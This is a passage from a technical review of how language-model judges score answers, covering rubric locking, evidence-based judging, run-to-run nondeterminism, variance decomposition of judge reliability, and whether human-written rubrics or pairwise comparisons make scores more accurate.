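| DREsS, essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| WebNLG, text generated from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |
| SummHF, summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |

On the ASAP essays, calibration alone accounts for a third of the improvement from 0.458 to 0.708. The remaining 0.167 is large, but it may not all come from the locked rubric and the evidence. The calibration for RULERS could use essay length, while the calibration for direct scoring had only the final score. Longer school essays tend to get higher marks, so length alone could improve the predictions. RULERS also had its largest advantage on the two sets of essays and a much smaller one on the other material. That fits the length explanation, though essay rubrics are more complicated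 and may benefit more from a checklist. A fairer test would have included essay length in the calibration for both methods.

Hong and colleagues also removed parts of RULERS one at a time. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors:

| Version | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS | WebNLG | SummHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RULERS | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.614 ± 0.029 | 0.398 ± 0.031 |
| Without locking | 0.677 ± 0.045 | 0.506 ± 0.023 | 0.548 ± 0.041 | 0.341 ± 0.031 |
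| Without evidence | 0.683 ± 0.041 | 0.509 ± 0.022 | 0.561 ± 0.032 | 0.374 ± 0.026 |
| Without matching the human distribution | 0.657 ± 0.060 | 0.491 ± 0.023 | 0.504 ± 0.019 | 0.340 ± 0.021 |

On the ASAP essays, the loss is 0.031 from removing locking and 0.024 from removing evidence, both smaller than the standard errors of the reduced versions. Across all four datasets, only one of the 12 losses, from removing the match to the human distribution on WebNLG, is more than twice its combined standard error. Every removal lowered performance, so each part probably helps a little. But the table is weak evidence that locking or quotations in particular made the scores more accurate. None of these tests shows how much essay length contributed, because the version without distribution matching kept the regression and the other two were meant to keep the rest of the pipeline.

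RULERS doesn't always score highest. On the SummHF summaries, another method beat it with both of the Llama judges tested. With GPT-4o-mini and only 50 calibration examples, it scored 0.281 on SummHF, against 0.362 for calibrated direct scoring, and it was still behind with 100 examples (0.339 against 0.374). On WebNLG with 50 examples, it scored 0.582, against 0.606 for CheckEval, a simpler checklist method. RULERS gives the regression more features to fit, which is probably why it needs more human scores. It also uses about 4,800 tokens per ASAP essay, compared with 1,400 for direct scoring. All the judges were GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and a stronger judge might gain less from so much structure.

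### Judging from the stored evidence alone

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested basing the verdict entirely on the evidence record, so that nothing outside the record could affect the result. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, compared 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Each judge saw every pair in both orders under each of four procedures, for a total of 24,000 judgments.

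In standard judging, the judge read both answers, explained its reasoning and chose one or called a tie. In structured judging, the judge also had to list criteria and exact evidence from both answers. Under the evidence lock, one call wrote down criteria and evidence without choosing a winner, and software stored and hashed the result. A separate call then made the choice from this record, without seeing the question or the answers. The pointwise lock also separated the two answers, assessing each in its own call before a third call compared the assessments.

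| Procedure | Agreement with people, Claude | Agreement with people, GPT-5 | Change in order inconsistency, Claude | Change in order inconsistency, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | – | – |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | −1.5 points | −0.5 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | +8.1 | +7.5 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | +7.7 | +4.4 |

Order inconsistency is how often the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. The reported changes are relative to standard judging, under which order inconsistency was 10.9% for Claude and 8.3% for GPT-5.

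Asking for evidence did no detectable harm, but results got worse under the evidence lock, which lets the final judge see only the stored evidence. Compared with structured judging, the lock reduced agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, and raised order inconsistency by 9.5 and 8.0 points respectively. The confidence intervals for all four differences exclude zero. The lock also did worse than standard judging on each of the three datasets with each judge, so one unusual dataset can't explain the result.

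The likely reason is that the written evidence leaves out something the final judge needs. A model checked Claude's explanations for the criterion that people had considered decisive, and found it in 73.4% of those from standard judging but only 65.2% of those from the evidence lock. However, the lock added a call, froze the record and removed the answers from view all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these changes made the results worse.

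Singh's results are compatible with those for RULERS because the two methods lock different things. RULERS locks the rubric. Its judge sees the whole text when it makes the checklist decisions and collects the quotations in the same call, so the decisions can still reflect something important that the quotations miss. Code then computes the trait scores from the decisions. Singh's method locks the evidence, so the final judge can't recover anything that the record leaves out. Singh's experiment also used no outside rubric, so it doesn't test whether locking one helps.

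Hong and colleagues' comparison includes AutoScore, a method closer to Singh's lock. One call extracts the relevant parts of a text, and another scores the text from those parts alone. After the same calibration with 200 examples, AutoScore did worse than direct scoring on three of the four datasets, including the ASAP essays (0.470 against 0.541), and about equally well on WebNLG. Singh sensibly recommends storing the evidence for auditors while still showing the judge the original answers when it decides.

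Writing the evidence down before scoring may also make a judge harder to mislead. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare summaries labelled with a supposed type of author. In most tests, the two summaries had the same content. When the researchers corrected misleading labels, judges that gave a direct verdict changed it in 76 to 85% of cases. Judges that first wrote fixed notes with quotations and then scored from them changed their verdict in only 5 to 22%. These judges were told to use only the notes, but the prompt seems to have still included the document and both summaries. The study gives no confidence intervals. Because a tie was usually the right answer, it is better evidence that the notes help a judge ignore labels than that they help it find the better of two unequal summaries.

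## How repeatable the scores are

Even with a complete record of how a judge scored an answer, running the judge again may produce a different score. This has six common causes, and a measure that controls one often has no effect on the others.

| Source of variation | What controls it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the same model | Temperature 0, or averaging repeated runs | Fixing the model version |
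| Numerical differences on shared servers | Serving software that does the arithmetic in a fixed order | Temperature 0 or a fixed random seed |
| Silent changes to a hosted model | Running a downloaded model on fixed software | Recording the model's name |
| A different judge | Keeping one judge, or averaging over several | Repeating runs of one judge |
| A reworded rubric | Locking the text, or averaging over wordings | Temperature 0 or repeated runs |
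| Criteria that admit two readings | Adding a rule that settles the point | More runs or more judges |

### Variation within one judge

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks among them. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. At higher settings a judge may explain its reasoning differently each time and give a different score. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older judges score the same answers 50 times. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, so error made up 23% and 42% of the variance in their scores. With that much error, if one answer gets an 8 and another gets a 9 in a single scoring, that is weak evidence that the second is better.

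Some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0, so averaging repeated runs is the main way to reduce their sampling noise. Averaging five independent runs cuts the sampling variance to a fifth but costs five times as much as a single run.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

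Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which Qwen3-235B answered the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of additions the same for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

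A team that runs its own judge can accept that tradeoff, but self-hosting alone doesn't make scores repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same problem in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens. The number and type of processors also affect repeatability. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the largest effects in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

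*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changes when the same comparison is repeated. Four judges, with fixed versions and temperature 0, each compared the same pairs of answers ten times. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs gave different verdicts in 0.13% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes were concentrated in close calls. On pairs where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

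This noise mostly averaged out in Gemini's rankings, and the same models made up its top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. With the noisier Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs. Ayyagari suspects the noise comes from the servers' arithmetic but did not isolate the cause.

### A new model version, judge or wording

An audit record identifies the model that a team used, but the provider may later change or withdraw that model. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends downloadable models where possible. For a hosted judge, it makes sense to regrade a fixed set of answers from time to time, because this can reveal a change in the model.

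Even a small, announced change of judge can alter rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in Ayyagari's test in opposite orders. Switching to a judge from another company had a larger effect. Gemini ranked 18 to 29% of pairs in the opposite order from the two Sonnet judges. (These figures are somewhat uncertain because a length limit cut off some answers.) Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight with every judge that tested them.

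The choice of judge affects scores more for some tasks than for others. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), it accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores overall, but 43.8% for summaries and only 0.6% for translations. The style of prompt accounted for 1.2% overall, and the combination of judge and prompt for another 5.6%, because a prompt that makes one judge stricter may not do the same to another. The choice of judge also made little difference in the Taiwanese examination study discussed in the next section.

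Locking the rubric ensures that everyone uses the same wording, but the scores may still depend on which wording the team chose. Rerunning the judge with the same wording can't reveal this. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives the extreme case of a judge that always returns the same score for the same prompt. Its reliability across repeated runs is a perfect 1, even if its scores change a lot when someone paraphrases the instructions.

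To measure the effect of wording, a team has to score the same answers with several versions of the rubric. Kishore recommends six to ten versions. These might list the score levels in a different order or ask for a different output format. Two experts should confirm that the versions mean the same thing, since a version with an extra criterion is a different rubric. Three versions are too few for a precise estimate. When Zhu simulated many studies of one judge, each with three wordings, the middle 90% of the reliability estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

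### Dividing up the variance

Variance decomposition estimates how much each of these sources contributes. Suppose several judges score the same answers from 0 to 1, and each judge uses several wordings of the rubric. A statistical model can then split the variance in the scores into parts, here with invented numbers:

| Part | Variance |
|---|---|
| Some answers score higher than others | 0.060 |
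| Some judges are stricter than others | 0.002 |
| Some wordings make judges stricter | 0.006 |
| Everything else (the residual) | 0.012 |

Dependability is the share of the variance that comes from the answers. With one judge and one wording, it is:

0.060 / (0.060 + 0.002 + 0.006 + 0.012) = 0.060 / 0.080 = 0.75

Now suppose the team averages the scores of two judges who each use three wordings. The variance from judges falls by half and the variance from wordings to a third. The residual falls to a sixth, because there are six scores for each answer:

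0.060 / (0.060 + 0.002/2 + 0.006/3 + 0.012/6) = 0.060 / 0.065 = 0.92

The typical error in an answer's score is the square root of the error variance, so it falls from √0.020 = 0.14 for a single score to √0.005 = 0.07 for the average of the six scores. If the pass mark is 0.70, a single score of 0.60 is within the typical error of passing. An average of 0.60 is a somewhat more reliable fail, because it is below the pass mark by more than the typical error.

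Six runs of one judge with one wording would cost about as much and improve dependability less. Even if the whole residual were run-to-run noise, dependability would reach only 0.060 / 0.070 = 0.86, because the differences between judges and wordings would remain. Overall strictness doesn't affect how the answers rank, so one judge with one wording ranks them with a reliability of 0.060 / 0.072 = 0.83.

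The calculation for six scores is a bit optimistic. Part of the residual may come from judges disagreeing about which answers are better, and that part shrinks only when more judges are added. If the whole residual came from this disagreement, dependability with two judges and three wordings would be 0.060 / 0.069 = 0.87.

In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated data, this kind of disagreement is the largest source of error. Three judges score 120 requests written by learners of English, with four wordings and five runs each. Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs is about 0.93, which looks excellent, but the reliability of a single score for ranking is only 0.74 once judges and wordings count as sources of error. Five runs raise it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two judges and two wordings raise it to 0.88. The numbers will differ for real judges, but the same calculation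 shows where to spend a limited budget.

A bias that all the judges share can even raise the coefficient. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated judges, and the decomposition counted its effect on the scores as a difference between answers.

### Rankings and single scores

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) compared how well judges agree on whole models with how well they agree on single outputs. Three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored the outputs of 32 models on 100 writing tasks at 11 temperature settings, giving 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the models almost identically by average score, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their intraclass correlation (ICC) on single outputs was only 0.67.

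Averaging over 100 tasks cancels out many disagreements. The models were also fairly easy to rank, because they ranged from small ones with no training in following instructions to strong reasoning models. The 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that the judges would agree on two closely matched models. It is also the wrong figure for a developer who plans to train a model on scores for individual outputs.

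Song and colleagues also report that sharing the rubric's structure alone restores 62% of the judges' total agreement. When each judge wrote its own rubric for each task, the average correlation between judges' scores was 0.24. It rose to 0.62 when all the judges used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but each wrote its own criteria under them. The rise of 0.38 is about 62% of the new correlation, which seems to be where the figure comes from.

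The result shows that judges agree much more when they have to assess the same broad qualities. High agreement in a study with a shared rubric is therefore partly due to the rubric, and the judges might not have agreed as much without it. This doesn't show that 62% of the agreement is false, because a main purpose of a rubric is to have judges assess the same things. If one teacher marks essays for grammar and another for argument, their marks will differ even if both are right.

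The experiment also changed both whether the judges shared headings and how specific those headings were. The judges' own headings were specific to the task, such as "Atmospheric Dread Construction" for a Gothic horror story, while the shared headings were generic and may have been easier to agree on. The experiment covered outputs from only two models. It had no human scores, so it can't show which rubrics made the judges more accurate.

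Judges can also agree because they miss the same problem. Gemini gave 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3 to a pitch for a tutoring company in China, and neither noticed that China had banned that kind of business in 2021. (How often judges' consensus departs from experts' is the subject of a later section.)

### When a criterion has two readings

More runs and more judges won't help when the rubric has no rule for the answer being graded. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example from the Thai bar examination. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers, using the official grading regulation and a reference answer. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but there is no rule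 for a correct conclusion that leaves out the decisive section of the law.

Three of the answers had this problem. One examiner treated the omission as fatal and gave them 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two thought the reasoning was still good enough and gave 6 to 8. All three examiners could see what was missing, so they disagreed about how much it mattered.

Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average score of at least 5, which the researchers count as agreeing with the majority. Three averaged between 4 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to the strict examiner, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5, so no model applied the strict reading consistently.

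Some of the models did not quite side with the majority. On one answer, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, while the three models studied most closely gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Those scores are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score between 1 and 7. Comparing the models with the average would make them look accurate, even though they had applied neither of the examiners' two readings.

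Overall, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for those three models and 0.36 for the examiners, which makes the models look far more consistent. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so nearly all of the gap came from one missing rule. The sample is tiny, and the examiners had not practised together beforehand, as examiners often do.

The regulation made the models more consistent with one another. Removing it from the prompt lowered alpha from 0.77 to 0.57, and removing the reference answer instead lowered it to 0.47. For the disputed answers, though, someone with the authority would have to choose a reading and add it to the rubric. Until then, reporting the score under each reading would be more honest than averaging them.

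### Why reliability depends on the answers

Reliability coefficients such as the ICC fall when the answers are close in quality, sometimes by a lot. In the worked example, the error variance for one judge and one wording was 0.020. Suppose one team tests this judge on answers that range from terrible to excellent, with a variance of 0.080, and another tests it only on good answers, with a variance of 0.005:

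- **Varied answers:** 0.080 / (0.080 + 0.020) = 0.80
- **Similar answers:** 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.020) = 0.20

The judge makes errors of the same size in both tests, but its result is above the conventional threshold of 0.7 in one and far below it in the other. Zhu criticises *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* for treating a result below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge.

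Zhu showed that KR-20 can be a poor measure of a judge's reliability. This coefficient for yes/no criteria measures whether answers that meet some criteria also tend to meet the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten criteria each and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

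Some kinds of error can raise the coefficient. Nearly all of Haiku's mistakes were accepting points that an answer didn't contain, and they clustered in particular questions and answers. If the same number of mistakes had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. Zhu therefore recommends reporting the spread of the answers beside any coefficient, and also calculating the coefficient on correct labels where they exist.

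The spread of the answers may also explain why Song and colleagues' judges agreed least on some of the best models, with an ICC of only 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers concluded that judges rely on surface features when the writing is good, but a good model's outputs may simply be close to one another in quality. The weakest of the 32 models, which averaged 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 10, also had one of the lowest correlations between judges. Nearly all its scores were at the bottom of the scale, which left little variation for the judges to agree on.

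## Whether a rubric makes the scores more accurate

To test whether a rubric makes a judge more accurate, researchers need to have the same judge grade the same answers with and without the rubric, then check both sets of scores against a standard that doesn't depend on the rubric. Few studies do all of this. Comparing different questions doesn't work well, because questions with detailed rubrics may be easier to grade. Human scores can also mislead if the raters used the same rubric as the judge, because the two should then agree more even if the rubric is poor.

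Yang and colleagues point out that every grading method is partly a definition of quality, so one method can't be the standard for judging another. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as questions with known answers, people's overall preferences, or model-written answers made deliberately better or worse. It also helps to test the parts of a rubric separately. A reference answer and a list of criteria do different jobs, and removing both at once can't show which one mattered.

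### Questions with official answers

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, by Jhen-Ke Lin, examines the parts of a rubric. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the published files of three Taiwanese national examinations and extracted each question with its official answer and marking criteria, where these existed. Lin chose 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects, including mathematics, geography and Chinese. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. The same six configurations then acted as judges. Each graded the six sheets, a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers three times, giving 3,456 verdicts (24 questions × 8 sheets × 6 judges × 3).

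Comparing different questions is a risky way to test whether rubrics help. The judges' intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.466 on questions with no published criteria and at least 0.94 on the rest. On the questions without criteria, the judges gave all six answers nearly the same mark, which lowers the ICC. Their scores for the same answer were no further apart than on the questions with the most detailed criteria. Most of the questions without criteria were also writing tasks, so the type of question could explain the result as easily as the missing criteria.

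Lin therefore took the 12 questions with the most detailed criteria and had the judges grade the same answers again with parts of the rubric missing:

| What the judge saw | ICC | Average score, compared with the full rubric | Spread between answers, compared with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | – | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither criteria nor official answer | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

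Scores run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the median for the five questions on which the judges could clearly separate the answers.

Removing the criteria made almost no difference as long as the judge still had the official answer. Removing the official answer too made the judges disagree more and mark more generously. Without it, a judge has to work out the answer, and how well it does depends on the question. Scores kept their full spread on a mathematics question and one of the civics questions, probably because the judges could solve them. On questions where a judge could only check the response against the official answer, the spread fell to about a third. The judges' reasoning effort also started to matter. Luna's scores were on average 0.143 away from the full-rubric consensus at low effort and 0.114 away at high effort.

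The experiment covered only 12 questions, and three of those were writing tasks with no official answer to remove. No human marked the responses, so the ICC measures only how well the judges agreed with one another. The blank sheet and the official answers provide some outside check. The blank sheet always scored zero and the official answers averaged 0.990, but that was easy when the judge had the same official answers in its prompt. The official answers still averaged 0.957 when the judges graded without any rubric, which is stronger evidence that they could usually recognise a correct answer. The higher scores therefore probably came from giving too much credit to wrong or incomplete answers.

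In the study, a cheap judge did as well as an expensive one. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges only 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised the score of Luna's own answers from 0.790 to 0.934 but changed the average score a judge gave by at most 0.006. The ICC between the two cheapest judges was 0.913, compared with 0.813 between the two most expensive, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high effort. For questions like these, a developer can probably save money on the judge and spend it on getting the rubric right. But even the cheap judges were fairly capable recent models, and the experiment doesn't show how much weaker a judge could be without doing worse.

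Lin also found no clear preference for longer answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.60 to 0.74), but Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored about the same on average (0.875 against 0.868). Lin concludes that the judges rewarded completeness, which often takes more words. This is plausible, but a bonus for length could also have hidden a real difference in quality between the two models. The earlier finding of no self-preference has the same weakness, since it rests on the same two models.

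An exam marked by people also suggests that the reference solution matters a lot. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' total marks on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students with the average of the totals from two people who marked each script independently. With Gemini's Flash-Lite model as the judge, the average error was 3.34 points out of 35. Removing the reference solution raised the error by about 0.8 points, and the judge went from marking 1.78 points too low on average to 3.30 points too high. Removing the breakdown of marks changed the error by at most 0.12 points. The prompt still contained a basic rubric, so this didn't test grading without any criteria.

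A reference solution can also make a judge less accurate. Removing the solution reduced the error of one older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, by 3.12 points. Habibullah and colleagues suspect that the model had been grading students too strictly against the reference code. On a second exam, from a machine learning course, removing the solution made almost no difference to this model's error.

Grading mathematical proofs may depend more on the mark scheme, because graders have to decide how much an incomplete proof is worth. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), hiding the mark scheme had little effect on the size of the judges' errors but made their rankings of the proofs match human graders' much less closely. Some of the small models, though, graded better without it.

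### Essays

An essay usually has no official answer, so an essay rubric mostly describes good and bad writing. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, tested how much of this description a judge needs. Four models graded 12,100 essays that English learners wrote for the TOEFL test. They used the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or no rubric beyond an instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5. Yoshida converted the scores to low, medium and high and compared them with expert ratings on the same scale.

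Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B all did significantly better with a rubric than without one. Using the full rubric instead of a summary raised the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) by less than 0.01 for Claude and Llama, and made no significant difference for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse as the rubric got longer, because its scores became too generous. The full rubric roughly doubled the length of the prompt, while the summary added about a quarter.

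The full rubric's tiny benefit is more striking because the experts had used the original rubric, which should have given the full version an advantage. But converting the scores to three levels may have hidden small improvements, and the models may have applied roughly the TOEFL examiners' criteria even without the rubric, since the prompt described a high-stakes English exam for second-language learners. QWK was only about 0.6, compared with the 0.8 to 0.9 that Yoshida gives as typical for two experts. All four models are old, so a current judge might agree with the experts more closely and might also need the rubric less.

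A shorter rubric isn't always as good. When Llama 4 graded school essays from the ASAP collection in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), replacing the detailed rubric with a generic one reduced QWK on one set from 0.638 to 0.561. A generic rubric leaves out whatever is particular to the assignment, whereas Yoshida's summary kept the main points of the TOEFL standard. A rubric's fit to the task probably matters more than its length.

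Neither experiment shows whether a rubric helps a judge separate good essays from very good ones. In Lin's study, the six models' essays scored within 0.04 of one another both with a detailed rubric of up to 26 levels and without a rubric. Only human marks could show whether the essays were about equally good or the judges were unable to tell them apart.

### Criteria from people and from the judge itself

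Many everyday requests have neither an official answer nor an established rubric, so someone has to write criteria for each prompt. The easiest option is to have the judge write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each with a label for the better answer. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing either answer. The test is close to fair because the judge and the answers stay the same and the labels don't depend on the criteria.

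| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because Zhang and colleagues had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. The judges' own criteria usually improved accuracy a little, and human criteria added another 22 to 28 percentage points.

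One prompt was a request for Java code that could convert every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric required an acknowledgement that this isn't realistic, while the model's rubric required particular software libraries and complete coverage. The model's rubric therefore favoured a converter falsely described as handling every case over an honest answer that handled some of them. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of criteria was largest for prompts about safety, where Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones. The models' criteria often left out when an answer should be a refusal, which the human criteria specified.

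Having the judge write more criteria didn't fix this. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with eight. Even good criteria didn't prevent every mistake. In one case, the judge wrote that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but still chose it for its better explanation.

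These gains are probably much larger than a developer would see on ordinary answers, because the benchmark concentrates on pairs that judges find hard. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks, where the model averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with its own. A judge that already chooses well may get worse when it must follow a mediocre list of criteria. The PReMISE tests described earlier, in which rubrics barely changed accuracy on general datasets, are also consistent with this.

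Even on RubricBench, the benefit of self-written criteria is doubtful. Sun and colleagues tested five judges on it and found an average accuracy of 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with the judge's own. Self-written criteria lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 56.1% to 51.8%, but Zhang and colleagues had found a rise from 40.2% to 46.7%. Both teams used the same judge and benchmark, so differences in their prompts or procedures must have mattered a great deal. The advantage of human-written criteria was much more consistent. With them, GPT-OSS-120B reached 83.1% accuracy in one study and 84.7% in the other.

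Other researchers have tried to get better criteria without having a person write them for every prompt. *RubricRAG* gives the model human-written rubrics for similar prompts, which made the model's own rubrics more like those of human experts. That doesn't establish that judges using the model's rubrics are more accurate.

Sun and colleagues measured accuracy. They gave a model pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred, and asked which criteria would distinguish the preferred answer from the other, rather than what makes an answer good. Their method collects these criteria in a bank and learns from the preferences how much weight to give each. It then adds criteria for pairs that the existing criteria still rank incorrectly or only narrowly rank correctly. Once the bank is finished, the method selects six criteria for each new prompt without using the answers.

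With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, almost the same as human-written criteria (83.1%). Giving the six selected criteria equal weight reduced accuracy to 64.3%, so the learned weights mattered at least as much as the wording. On the general benchmarks, the method scored 87.2%, only 0.2 points more than the same judge with no rubric. On RubricBench's safety prompts, it scored 83.8%, well below the 92.5% for human-written criteria.

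The method still depends on people, since it learned from almost 37,000 pairs with human preferences from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets behind RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the raters' general tastes may still carry over, and the method might do worse with raters who want something different. Although the learned and human criteria had similar averages, on 26.8% of the pairs one led to the right choice and the other to the wrong one.

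### Rubric scoring against pairwise comparison

The best-known evidence against rubrics comes from JudgmentBench, the study of legal work by Yang and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court order. The prompt asked for work that was excellent, good or intermediate in depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The requested levels served as a standard independent of either grading method.

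For each task, a lawyer read three responses, one from each level, and either scored them with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs without one. The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. The researchers pooled the judgments on each task to rank the three levels. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for pairwise comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

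The difference is smaller for individual judgments. Lawyers preferred the response from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, while the rubric scores ranked it higher in 54.2%, with ties counting as half. Pooling many judgments that are right two-thirds of the time can produce an almost perfect ranking, but it can't correct a mistake that the rubric causes every lawyer to make.

Eight language models also did better with pairwise comparison than with the rubrics. These are the results for the lawyers and five of the models:

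| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

The response from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. A judge that knew no law could therefore have beaten everyone in the table by always choosing the longer response. Claude Opus 4.8's large lead over the lawyers may not mean that it is a much better judge of legal work.

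To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons they had made before. This time, the researchers had regenerated the weaker response so that it was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent response in 70.3% of these comparisons, and now did so in only 43.7%. Suppose that length (L) helped the excellent response at first and later hurt it by the same amount, while its other qualities (Q) helped it equally both times:

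0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about 66% (0.133 / 0.203) of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of about 44 to 94%. The association may also reflect quality rather than bias, because a longer legal memo may be better if it covers more exceptions, and lengthening the weaker response may have improved it.

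By this calculation, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent response 57% of the time if neither response had an advantage in length. That is only slightly higher than the 54.2% for rubric scores, though the two figures come from different sets of responses and length may have influenced the rubric scores too. Pairwise comparison may still be better, but any advantage is much smaller than the difference between 0.908 and 0.150 suggests.

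The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the qualities that the prompts varied. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria corresponded to one of the six qualities, but most of those 67 were about completeness. About three-quarters of the single-criterion comparisons between responses from different levels were ties. The rubrics may therefore have given lawyers little chance to reward deeper analysis or better judgment. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that filtering out criteria on which judges disagree improved agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench, which also suggests that these particular criteria were part of the problem.

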